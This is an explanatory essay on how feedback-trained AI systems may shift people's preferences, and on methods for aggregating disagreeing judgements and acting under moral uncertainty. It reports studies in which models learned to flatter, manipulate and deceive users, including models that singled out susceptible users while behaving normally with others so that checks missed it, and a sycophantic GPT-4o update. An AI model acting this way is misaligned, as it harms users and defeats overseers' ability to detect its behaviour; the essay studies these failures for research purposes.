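A system that learns from clicks usually credits each step with the person's reaction at the time. Over *H* steps, constant pushing earns

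−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, pushing earns more as soon as *H* exceeds 2, and it earns 800 over ten steps. A small reward for leaving him alone wouldn't change this. At 10 a step, leaving him alone for three steps earns 30, while three pushes earn 100.

Changing Bob's score for becoming a conspiracy theorist from −100 to −1,000, to reflect a stronger dislike of the idea, doesn't solve the problem, because pushing him still gives a higher total over 12 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob may make his scores more extreme to protect himself, the converted Bob may do the same, and this could go on without end. Adding the scores also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which is hard to justify.

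They prove a more general result for simple cases in which the person can change only once, and permanently. If the changed person would give the system higher rewards on average than the unchanged one ever would, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Suppose the assistant loses 100 points in complaints when it changes the mother, then gains one extra point a day. It makes up the loss in 100 days, and a family may keep an assistant for years. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system only has to learn which actions lead to high scores.

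### Locking preferences in

An obvious remedy is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. This works if the system starts learning from him before he has seen any conspiracy theories, since it then leaves his views alone. If he already believes them, it keeps showing him more. Even if he drifts back to his old view, it pushes him towards believing again, because only his initial preferences count. This problem is called preference lock-in. Retraining the model every month may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

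Lock-in could be especially harmful when people hope to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring by initial preferences doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, valuing it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps urging him on to serve an ambition he no longer has.

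### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Objective | Preferences that score the system's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob even over a single step, because his earlier objection never counts |
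| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Leaves doing nothing as the only option in most of the examples |
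| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring everything later | Still favours influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Requires that judgement, and can still move the person away from the chosen preferences |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

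The examples have only a few states, and the researchers chose the numbers, so the table shows that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. But they tested every objective assuming perfect knowledge of the person's possible preferences and of how these change. A real system would have to learn both.

### What training for approval has done

The best-known case in a deployed product involves sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

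The update combined several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made this worse, because users can favour agreeable answers. The company's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a trial of the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

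This explanation is plausible, though OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate tests of them. The episode suggests that ratings can teach a model to please, which is only part of the loop. It doesn't show that anyone's values changed in those few days.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win good ratings from simulated users who wanted help such as therapy or practical advice. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a check on typical users could have found nothing wrong. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some cases, but in others the models manipulated users in subtler ways.

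Flattery is common in ordinary products too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

### Whether AI advice changes moral judgements

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, pulling a switch would divert the trolley towards one person. In the other, the only way to stop it was to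 push a stranger off a bridge.

The participants tended to follow whichever advice they had read, and in the bridge case the advice changed which verdict the majority gave. It influenced them even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it, so designers may not be able to detect influence by asking people whether they feel influenced.

Advice can affect behaviour as well. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Advice that encouraged lying made people less honest, while advice that encouraged honesty had no detectable effect. AI-written and human-written advice had about the same effect, and telling people that an algorithm had written the advice made no difference.

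Both experiments used artificial situations. Cheng and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary life. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

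That last finding is a methodological worry as well as a moral one, because the answers that shifted people's judgements would also have earned higher ratings. If the daughter asks the assistant whether to apologise to a friend and it assures her that she did nothing wrong, she may not apologise, may rate the answer highly, and may leave a record suggesting that she doesn't care much about apologies. The experiment compared two chatbots and measured what people intended after one conversation. It remains unknown whether months of such conversations would change what someone believes is right.

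### Shorter horizons and later feedback

One countermeasure is to limit how far ahead the system plans. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob if it scores his reactions as they occur. It also can't learn any form of influence that takes more steps than it plans for.

Some influence benefits the system immediately, though. A misleading headline gains a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system with a short horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may make it worthwhile to cultivate a compulsive habit. In one case they constructed, influence is worthwhile only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would wrongly conclude that the system was safe in between.

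Another approach is to delay the feedback until people know the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot that falsely claims one does will get a good rating at the end of the conversation and a bad one after delivery. In their method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and a language model judge sees the result before rating the conversation. A false claim about the product can't improve the simulated outcome, so the chatbot has less to gain from making one.

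With immediate ratings, the judge's satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, each with a requirement that the product had to meet. Benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

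| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence for waiting to collect ratings when the problem is a false expectation.

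Delayed feedback doesn't help much when the system changes the values by which people judge the outcome. The people in the study judged their purchases by the same requirement before and after they learned the outcome, but what Bob wants changes, and if we ask him at the end, he will say he is delighted. In his case, delayed feedback amounts to the final-reward objective, which converts him even faster. The mother's assistant could reasonably wait to learn whether an alert was a false alarm. It should be more cautious about her later opinion on how much privacy a daughter deserves, because a year of alerts may have shaped it.

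### Comparison groups

To measure a system's influence, a designer has to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, because data from users alone can't show the effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment from before the 2018 American elections in which researchers randomly chose people to deactivate Facebook. Those who did followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

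A company could do the same with home assistants by giving some families a version that never comments on teenagers' privacy. If 55% of parents with the full version ended up wanting to read their children's messages, compared with 45% of the others, the comments would have raised the share by about ten percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes around 400 families in each group. The company would also need to ask both groups the same questions outside the assistant, so that the assistant's wording didn't affect only one of them.

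The result would be an average, which might hide a small number of parents who had changed a great deal, like the 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulations. It also wouldn't show how the assistant had affected any particular family. To check that, the assistant could randomly choose some topics on which it never offers an opinion, then compare how far the parents' views drift on those topics and on the others. This would be a rough check at best, since comments about missed classes could easily affect what a parent thinks about parties.

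### Limits on influence

A stricter approach is to design the learning process so that the system can't steer it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two standards. A process is unriggable if the system can't push it towards a reward function the system prefers. The higher standard is for the process to be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function is a fact the system's actions can reveal but not alter. The two standards are equivalent on average if the set of possible environments is large enough. Otherwise, an unriggable process still allows some manipulation.

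A learning process that the system can rig may lead it to do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose the assistant always keeps secrets, which is worth 5 if the mother favours silence and 1 if she wants to be told. Left to herself, she is equally likely to settle on either view, so the assistant expects a score of 3. It could also lecture her until she is sure to favour silence. The lectures annoy her, which subtracts 1 whichever view she holds, but the assistant now expects 5 − 1 = 4. It therefore lectures her, although not lecturing would be better by either standard.

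A designer can prevent this by having the assistant learn only from answers it could not have affected, such as those the mother gave before it arrived. But this brings back the risk of lock-in, and it treats her preferences as settled when she may still be working out what she thinks.

Kanwal and Tran would let the system influence people under five constraints. The system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the course of events in hindsight. The system should shift their preferences only within a limit, and it should not increase their factual errors. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

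For the limit on influence, they compare the person's expected preferences at each time *t* with those expected under a baseline, such as having no assistant or, in education, having a human tutor. If *g*(*t*) is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy

*g*(0) + *g*(1) + … + *g*(*T*) ≤ *B*, and *g*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*,

where *B* is a total budget and *δ* is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

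The combination would deal with Bob better than any single rule. He would endorse his conversion afterwards, but it would give him many false beliefs and probably exceed the budget. The budget has odd effects, however. If the assistant teaches the mother something that shifts the weight she gives to privacy by 0.05 for a year, the weekly gaps add up to 52 × 0.05 = 2.6. A scare that shifts it by 0.26 and wears off after ten weeks also adds up to 2.6, so the formula counts a small, lasting lesson the same as a passing scare about five times the size. The formula can also miss influence altogether, because it compares expected preferences. The gap could be zero for an assistant that was equally likely to make her much stricter or much more lenient.

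Better measures could fix such problems. The larger gap is that Kanwal and Tran leave others to set the baseline and the limits, and have not yet tested the constraints in an experiment.

### Help also changes people

One objection to all these countermeasures is that everyone who helps us influences us. Teachers change what their pupils care about, and a therapist who never changed any patient's wishes would often have failed. Kanwal and Tran regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and criticise the unambiguous-desirability objective because a system following it would so often do nothing.

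The objection is right that influence is not wrong in itself, and an example from Carroll and colleagues supports it. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she exercises, feels energised and is glad it nudged her. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the other system convert Bob, so no formula based only on the scores can get both cases right.

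The difference has to come from facts that the scores omit, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise tends to help. It also matters what the person agreed to. If Diana asked on Sunday for a nudge on Tuesday evening, the trainer has a reason to ignore some grumbling, but her request doesn't give it permanent permission to do so. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to disregard that and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have reconsidered a rule that was making her miserable. People help friends in this position without a general theory, usually by reminding them of what they said before and then letting them decide.

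How the family's assistant influences the mother is easier to judge than how much it does. It could tell her that children sometimes miss a class because someone there is bullying them, which is true, relevant to her decision, and something she can check. Or it could send her the most alarming story it can find each evening because she always opens them. Both might change her answer about missed classes by the same amount, in which case an influence budget would count them equally. Designers can make the second approach less likely by not rewarding the assistant for how often she opens its messages, and by not treating her next answer about missed classes as independent evidence of what she wanted all along.

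## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Even an assistant that learned the mother's views without shaping them would still have to deal with the father's, and the company that sells it has to choose default behaviour for families who disagree with one another. Economists use the term "aggregation" for combining many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Designers often do this without noticing during the learning stage, by putting everyone's answers in one file and fitting one model to them.

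### Pooling answers is already a vote

A reward model trained on pooled answers is given the options but not who chose between them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. They proved that a logistic model fitted to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

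Suppose a school asks 100 parents what an assistant should do when a pupil confides that she has missed a class. The assistant can keep the secret (A), urge her to tell her parents (B), or tell them itself (C). Fifty-five parents rank the options A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the secret | 110 | 0 | 110 |
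| B: urge her to tell | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C: tell her parents | 0 | 45 | 45 |

A would win a head-to-head vote against either rival by 55 to 45, but B comfortably wins the Borda count. A logistic model fitted to all the parents' pairwise choices also puts B first, with scores of 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. It therefore predicts that a parent will choose B over A 63% of the time, although only 45% of parents do.

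*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of why. Fitting adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Parents choose A in 55% of its comparisons, and the model's predictions for A, 37% against B and 73% against C, also average 55%. So an option that wins more often overall always gets a higher score, even if it loses a particular contest.

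The result holds exactly if there are unlimited data, every pair comes up equally often, and the model can give each option any score. If C made up less than a tenth of the options in the comparisons, A would come first. A would also come first if the designer replaced the split on each pair with a majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. Real reward models also score options through shared features, so one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. Such a model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

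Majority rule favours A, since most parents think it is the best option. If the school chose B, they could fairly complain that a minority had overruled them. The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 45 parents think A is the worst thing the assistant could do. Critics of the Borda count usually object that it favours bland options for this reason. An assistant trained with it might learn to recommend talking things over, whatever had happened.

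B's victory is also easy to overturn. If the 55 parents falsely ranked C above B, A would get 110 points, C 100 and B 90. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose answers train a model have an incentive to misreport in this way. A would also win, by 210 points to B's 190, if a paraphrase of A were added and every parent ranked it just below the original. Language models often generate the options that people compare, and they produce many versions of some answers and few of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but a designer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

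To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data from raters who judged helpfulness and others who judged harmlessness. The model identified where the two aims conflicted without data on which raters had which instructions. When the researchers then favoured answers that scored high even at the low end of their range, the model was much less likely to prefer answers to prompts designed to get round safety training. But a wide range, like an even split of verdicts in COMETH, can mean either that groups disagree or that everyone is unsure.

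### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

1. It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
3. The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
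4. No single person always gets their way.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. Every parent thinks C is worse than B, but if the school took C off the list, A would beat B by 55 to 45. Majority voting on each pair can break the first condition. If one parent ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

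The theorem shows that every rule fails for some set of rankings, but that might not be the set at hand. The school's options run from most to least secretive, and no parent ranks the middle one last. When people's rankings fit a line like this, majority preferences can't form a cycle, so A's head-to-head victory breaks none of Arrow's conditions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options. And it covers only rules that use rankings alone, so a rule that also used how much people care could avoid this result, if there were some way to compare strength of feeling between people.

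Designers can still use such conditions to describe which of them a trained model fails to meet. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, recommend using them to audit learned systems, whose training objectives often act as voting rules that nobody deliberately chose.

### A voting system built from Moral Machine data

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) chose their voting rule openly. They used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, who tended to spare the young and the high-status. They fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices, then averaged the weights. For a new dilemma, they used the averaged weights to predict how people would rank the options, and a voting rule to pick the winner. They proved that, under their model, many common rules,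 including the Borda count, would pick the same option, so the averaging matters far more than the choice of voting rule.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, objected that averaging gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence. In an invented example, the options in each dilemma differ in two features. A majority of 70% cares only about the first, with weights (1, 0), and a minority of 30% cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The average is (0.7, 0.3). If the differences between options are spread evenly over all directions, the minority gets its way in 26% of the cases on which the groups disagree. If the minority's weights are (−0.87, 0.5) instead, the groups disagree much more often, and the minority gets its way in only 13% of those cases. A minority that wants the exact opposite of the majority never gets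 its way.

Feffer and colleagues also considered what happens if the groups misreport their preferences to shift the average. Sometimes the groups cannot settle on strategies, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their fitted weights tend to be larger. The designer can prevent this by rescaling the weights first.

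### When choices hide how strongly people care

Rankings don't show how much each person has at stake. Suppose the parents at two schools submit the same rankings as before, and we could measure how good each option is for each parent on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Value of A, B, C to the 55 | Value of A, B, C to the 45 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First school | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.945 |
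| Second school | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.505 |

Majority voting picks A at both schools and the Borda count picks B at both, so each is badly wrong at one of them. Researchers call this loss distortion:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value achieved.

Majority voting has a distortion of about 1.7 (0.945/0.55) at the first school, and the Borda count has a distortion of about 1.9 at the second. A method's overall distortion is the highest distortion it has over all possible populations.

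Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people choose with some randomness, following the logistic rule with the same consistency *β* for everyone. The randomness helps because people who barely care will often choose the option they like slightly less. If *β* is 4, the 55 parents at the first school choose A over B only 60% of the time, while the other 45 almost always choose B, so B wins 66% of the comparisons. At the second school, A wins 72%, so the pooled choices now favour the better option at both schools.

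Some loss remains, because the S-shaped curve distorts the strength of people's feelings. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) / (1 − exp(−*β*)),

which is about 2.1 when *β* is 4. Nash learning, which looks for an answer or a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, reaches this limit as the data grow. The standard way to train chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and trains the chatbot to score well on it. When *β* is large, its worst case is at least about twice as bad.

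The gap widens when developers limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point, as they usually do. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this limit, but the worst-case distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with *β*, and is unbounded if the two answers in a pair need not be sampled independently.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) judge RLHF more favourably in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, describing it in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The two papers, which share Haghtalab as an author, measure distortion in the same way but make different assumptions. The exponential result covers every combination of starting chatbot and comparison data, including cases where people compare answers that the chatbot would hardly ever give. Oko and colleagues focus on that mismatch, and they analyse a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards to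 keep them from becoming too extreme.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the data. At the school, B overtook A only when C was common enough in the comparisons. If the assistant would almost never tell the parents itself, comparisons with C reveal little about what it should do, but they can still change which answer wins. It therefore seems sensible to collect comparisons between answers the current system actually gives.

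Both papers assume that people choose more consistently when they care more, but this is doubtful for moral judgements. Halpern and colleagues suggest richer questions as a remedy. Under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out how opinions are distributed, and the time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Guarantees for each group

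The average can be high even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Its algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. For a woman who is a parent and over sixty, it blends the mixes for all three groups. After she compares two answers, it adjusts those mixes towards the one she chose, and gives more influence to the mixes that did better than the current blend. It needs only one comparison per person, but it needs more people in total when the smallest group is smaller.

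The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups. They generated the comparisons from the ratings, so they could check how much people would have liked the coffee chosen for them. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population, which did worse than choosing a coffee at random (1.12).

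Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, so other groups might gain less. In the main test, the simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case for which the theory offers no guarantee. The method did well anyway, and it still beat Nash learning when the researchers added noise.

The improvement comes from giving different people different things. This works for coffee, and perhaps for advice, but not for a decision that several people have to share. For example, the assistant can't both tell the mother her daughter's secret and keep it from her.

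### Other ways to handle a split

For shared decisions, one alternative is to protect whoever would do worst. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to find the decision rule with the highest average benefit subject to a limit on how much any person or group may be harmed. The strictest version makes the worst-off person's outcome as good as possible, which can greatly reduce the average benefit. It would reject an option worth 0.9 to 99 people and 0.4 to one person in favour of an option worth 0.41 to everyone. A looser limit, such as requiring at least 0.3 for each person, would allow the first option. The method assumes that a weighted sum of features can represent what each person wants, and it needs separate estimates of people's weights, which anonymous pooled data can't provide.

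Another approach gives each view influence in proportion to its support. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) motivates this approach with a near-tie. If 51% of people favour one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning choose that answer every time, and a two-point shift in support reverses the policy. A proportional system would give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time.

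The simplest way to give each option a chance equal to its share of first choices is to pick a person at random and follow their first choice, but pairwise comparisons don't always reveal first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is nobody's first choice. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them in reverse, but then B is the first choice of half the people. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are compatible with the comparisons, and build a policy that chooses each option with a probability of at least some fraction of its share. The policy also limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences.

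Proportionality makes sense when an assistant gives many separate pieces of advice. It is harder to defend for a promise, because a girl who confides in an assistant needs to know whether it will keep her secret, and a 55% chance that it will doesn't tell her. Proportionality also gives a cruel view its share of the decisions.

A designer could instead keep the disagreement in the model. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models so that, for any two answers, the weighted share of models preferring the first matches the share of people who do. Two models would reproduce the 100 parents' preferences exactly, one ranking A, B, C with a weight of 0.55 and the other ranking B, C, A with a weight of 0.45. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard in general, but the researchers prove that a small set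 can come close, and that removing models with extreme rankings need not make it much less accurate. The models may not correspond to real groups of people, since many populations could have given the same answers.

A designer can use each reward model to train a separate version of a chatbot. The system could then show users the range of answers, let them choose a version, or pick one at random according to the weights. None of these options settles what to do when the system can take only one action, but the designer can at least see the disagreement before deciding.

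Personal models go furthest in accommodating disagreement. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that standard training averages over people's differences and so serves some subgroups poorly. It infers a hidden description of each user and adapts the reward model to it. The risk is that everyone hears their own opinions repeated, which is partly why *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* favours a small set of models.

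| Approach | What it would do with the 100 parents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the worst-off group | Choose B at the first school and A at the second | A very small group can block a large gain for everyone else |
| Proportional influence | Choose A 55% of the time and B 45% | Nobody can rely on what the system will do |
| A set of reward models | Keep two rankings, weighted 0.55 and 0.45 | Somebody still has to choose when there is only one decision |
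| Personal models | Follow each parent's own ranking | Parents and children in one home share the result |

### How far language models miss the spread of opinion

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing language models reflect disagreement. The researchers built the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum used in the rewording tests, with 51,776 judgements from readers on whether the writer had behaved acceptably. A language model rewrote the posts to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only those that no longer looked as if they came from there. They then asked ten models, all now fairly old, to judge each dilemma as many times as people had.

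The GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points. Pooling the verdicts of all ten models reduced this to 22 points. The models did well where people agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they kept giving the same verdict. Some of this error is due to chance, because with about 32 judgements per dilemma, even a model that matched human opinion perfectly would be off by about 10 points when opinion was evenly divided.

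The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Nine of the ten values that people mentioned most were among the models' top ten, but the top ten made up 82% of the values the models mentioned and only 35% of those people mentioned. When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with values that people tend to raise on each topic, agreement with human judgements improved by 64%.

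The study doesn't show that training on pooled answers caused the gap, and Reddit commenters aren't a representative sample of humanity. Nor should a model always match the split in their opinions. If half the commenters approve of something cruel, a model shouldn't approve of it half the time. But when someone asks for advice on a divided question, hearing that people disagree, and why, would usually help them more than one confident verdict.

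### Who is counted

The result of any method of combining judgements depends on whose judgements are included. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer not to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The answers become slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who needed a grant may never learn that they could afford to go. A rule that took account of how strongly people feel would help, but only if enough low-income students were among the customers.

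Brodkey and colleagues' method guarantees protection for the groups that the designer names, so a minority that nobody thought to name has no guarantee of its own.

The school in the example polled 100 parents and no pupils. Suppose it also asked 100 pupils, and 80 of them ranked the options A, B, C while the other 20 ranked them B, A, C. A would then win the Borda count by 290 points to 265, and the assistant would keep the secret. One could argue that the pupils' answers should count for more, because the secrets are theirs, or for less, because a fifteen-year-old may not see the danger she is in. The voting rule can't settle that argument, because someone has to decide how much each person's answer counts before the rule can be applied.

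## Choosing an action when the moral answer is uncertain

Suppose the assistant knows whose answers count and has combined them, but is still unsure whether to tell the mother about the missed afternoons. It gives a 60% probability to the view that the parents of a fifteen-year-old are entitled to know, and 40% to the view that a confidence should stay secret unless someone is in danger. Silence scores 0 on both views. Telling the mother scores +1 on the first view, where it is slightly better than silence, and −10 on the second, where it is a serious betrayal.

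*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) supplies the usual vocabulary for such cases. A credence is a degree of belief in a moral view, such as the 60% here. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to one moral view. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the decision-maker's beliefs would prefer it.

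### Four rules for the same case

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely view, which here means telling the mother. This rule ignores how much is at stake on the other view. It also depends on how finely the assistant divides the views. If the assistant splits the 60% view into two versions, one based on parents' rights and one on the child's welfare, each might have a credence of 30%, and the view that favours silence would then be the most likely.

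MacAskill and colleagues instead defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default. The assistant multiplies each view's score by its credence in that view and adds the results. Telling comes to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so the assistant should stay silent.

A third rule normalises the scales, stretching or shrinking each view's scores until they have the same spread, then averages them. With only two options, the gap between their scores is then the same size on both views. The assistant therefore follows the view with the higher credence and tells the mother.

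In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a fourth approach, an imaginary parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. If the delegates hold a simple majority vote on this question alone, the 60 outvote the 40. But they can bargain when they have several questions to decide. The 40 might give up their votes on bedtimes and screen time, which matter less on their view, in return for silence about the missed classes. Bargaining lets the parliament account for stakes without comparing scores between views, but somebody has to specify how the delegates bargain, and different procedures could lead to different decisions.

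### Comparing scores from different views

Dividing the second view's scores by ten changes the score for telling from −10 to −1. The expected choiceworthiness of telling becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, so the assistant should tell the mother. The rescaling lowers the credence in the parents' view above which the assistant should tell her from 10/11, or about 91%, to 50%.

Yet the second view hasn't changed, because it still ranks silence above telling and implies the same trade-offs between any other options. Many moral views provide at most what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale, which fixes how large one difference is relative to another but leaves the unit and the zero point open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some views only rank the options, and some leave certain pairs unranked. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the assistant needs to know how a unit on one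 view compares with a unit on another. MacAskill and colleagues therefore choose the rule according to the information available, and depart from their default when expected choiceworthiness is not well defined.

Learning the scores from behaviour doesn't give different moral views a common unit. Fitted weights are larger for people who choose more consistently, so a view learned from a decisive father would have larger weights than one learned from a hesitant mother, regardless of which parent cared more.

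Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that people could provide a common scale by saying what a morally uncertain agent should do in various situations. For example, a designer could ask the mother how probable the second view must be before the assistant should keep quiet. If she says 25%, she is treating 0.75 × 1 as equal to 0.25 × 3, so telling should score −3 on the second view. If the assistant's credence in that view is 40%, the total for telling is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, which favours silence. This method makes the comparison explicit, but the 3 comes from the mother's own moral judgement, and the father's answer might imply 10.

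### Fanaticism

A view with low credence can control the decision if its scores are large enough. Suppose the assistant has 99% credence in a view that scores telling at +1, and 1% in a view that scores any breach of confidence at −1,000. The expected score of telling is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the 1% view determines the result. Szabo and Modgil (2026, *Accounting for Context*) call an outcome fanatical when a theory with little support has an outsized effect on the result. If a view treats a prohibition as absolute and scores a breach at minus infinity, any credence above zero in that view is enough to rule out the breach. If another view scores silence at minus infinity, the calculation can't compare the options.

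One reply is to accept the result. People already take precautions against small risks of great harm, and a 1% chance that the daughter had taken an overdose would justify waking her mother. But we have evidence of how harmful an overdose is, whereas the −1,000 may only reflect an arbitrary choice of unit.

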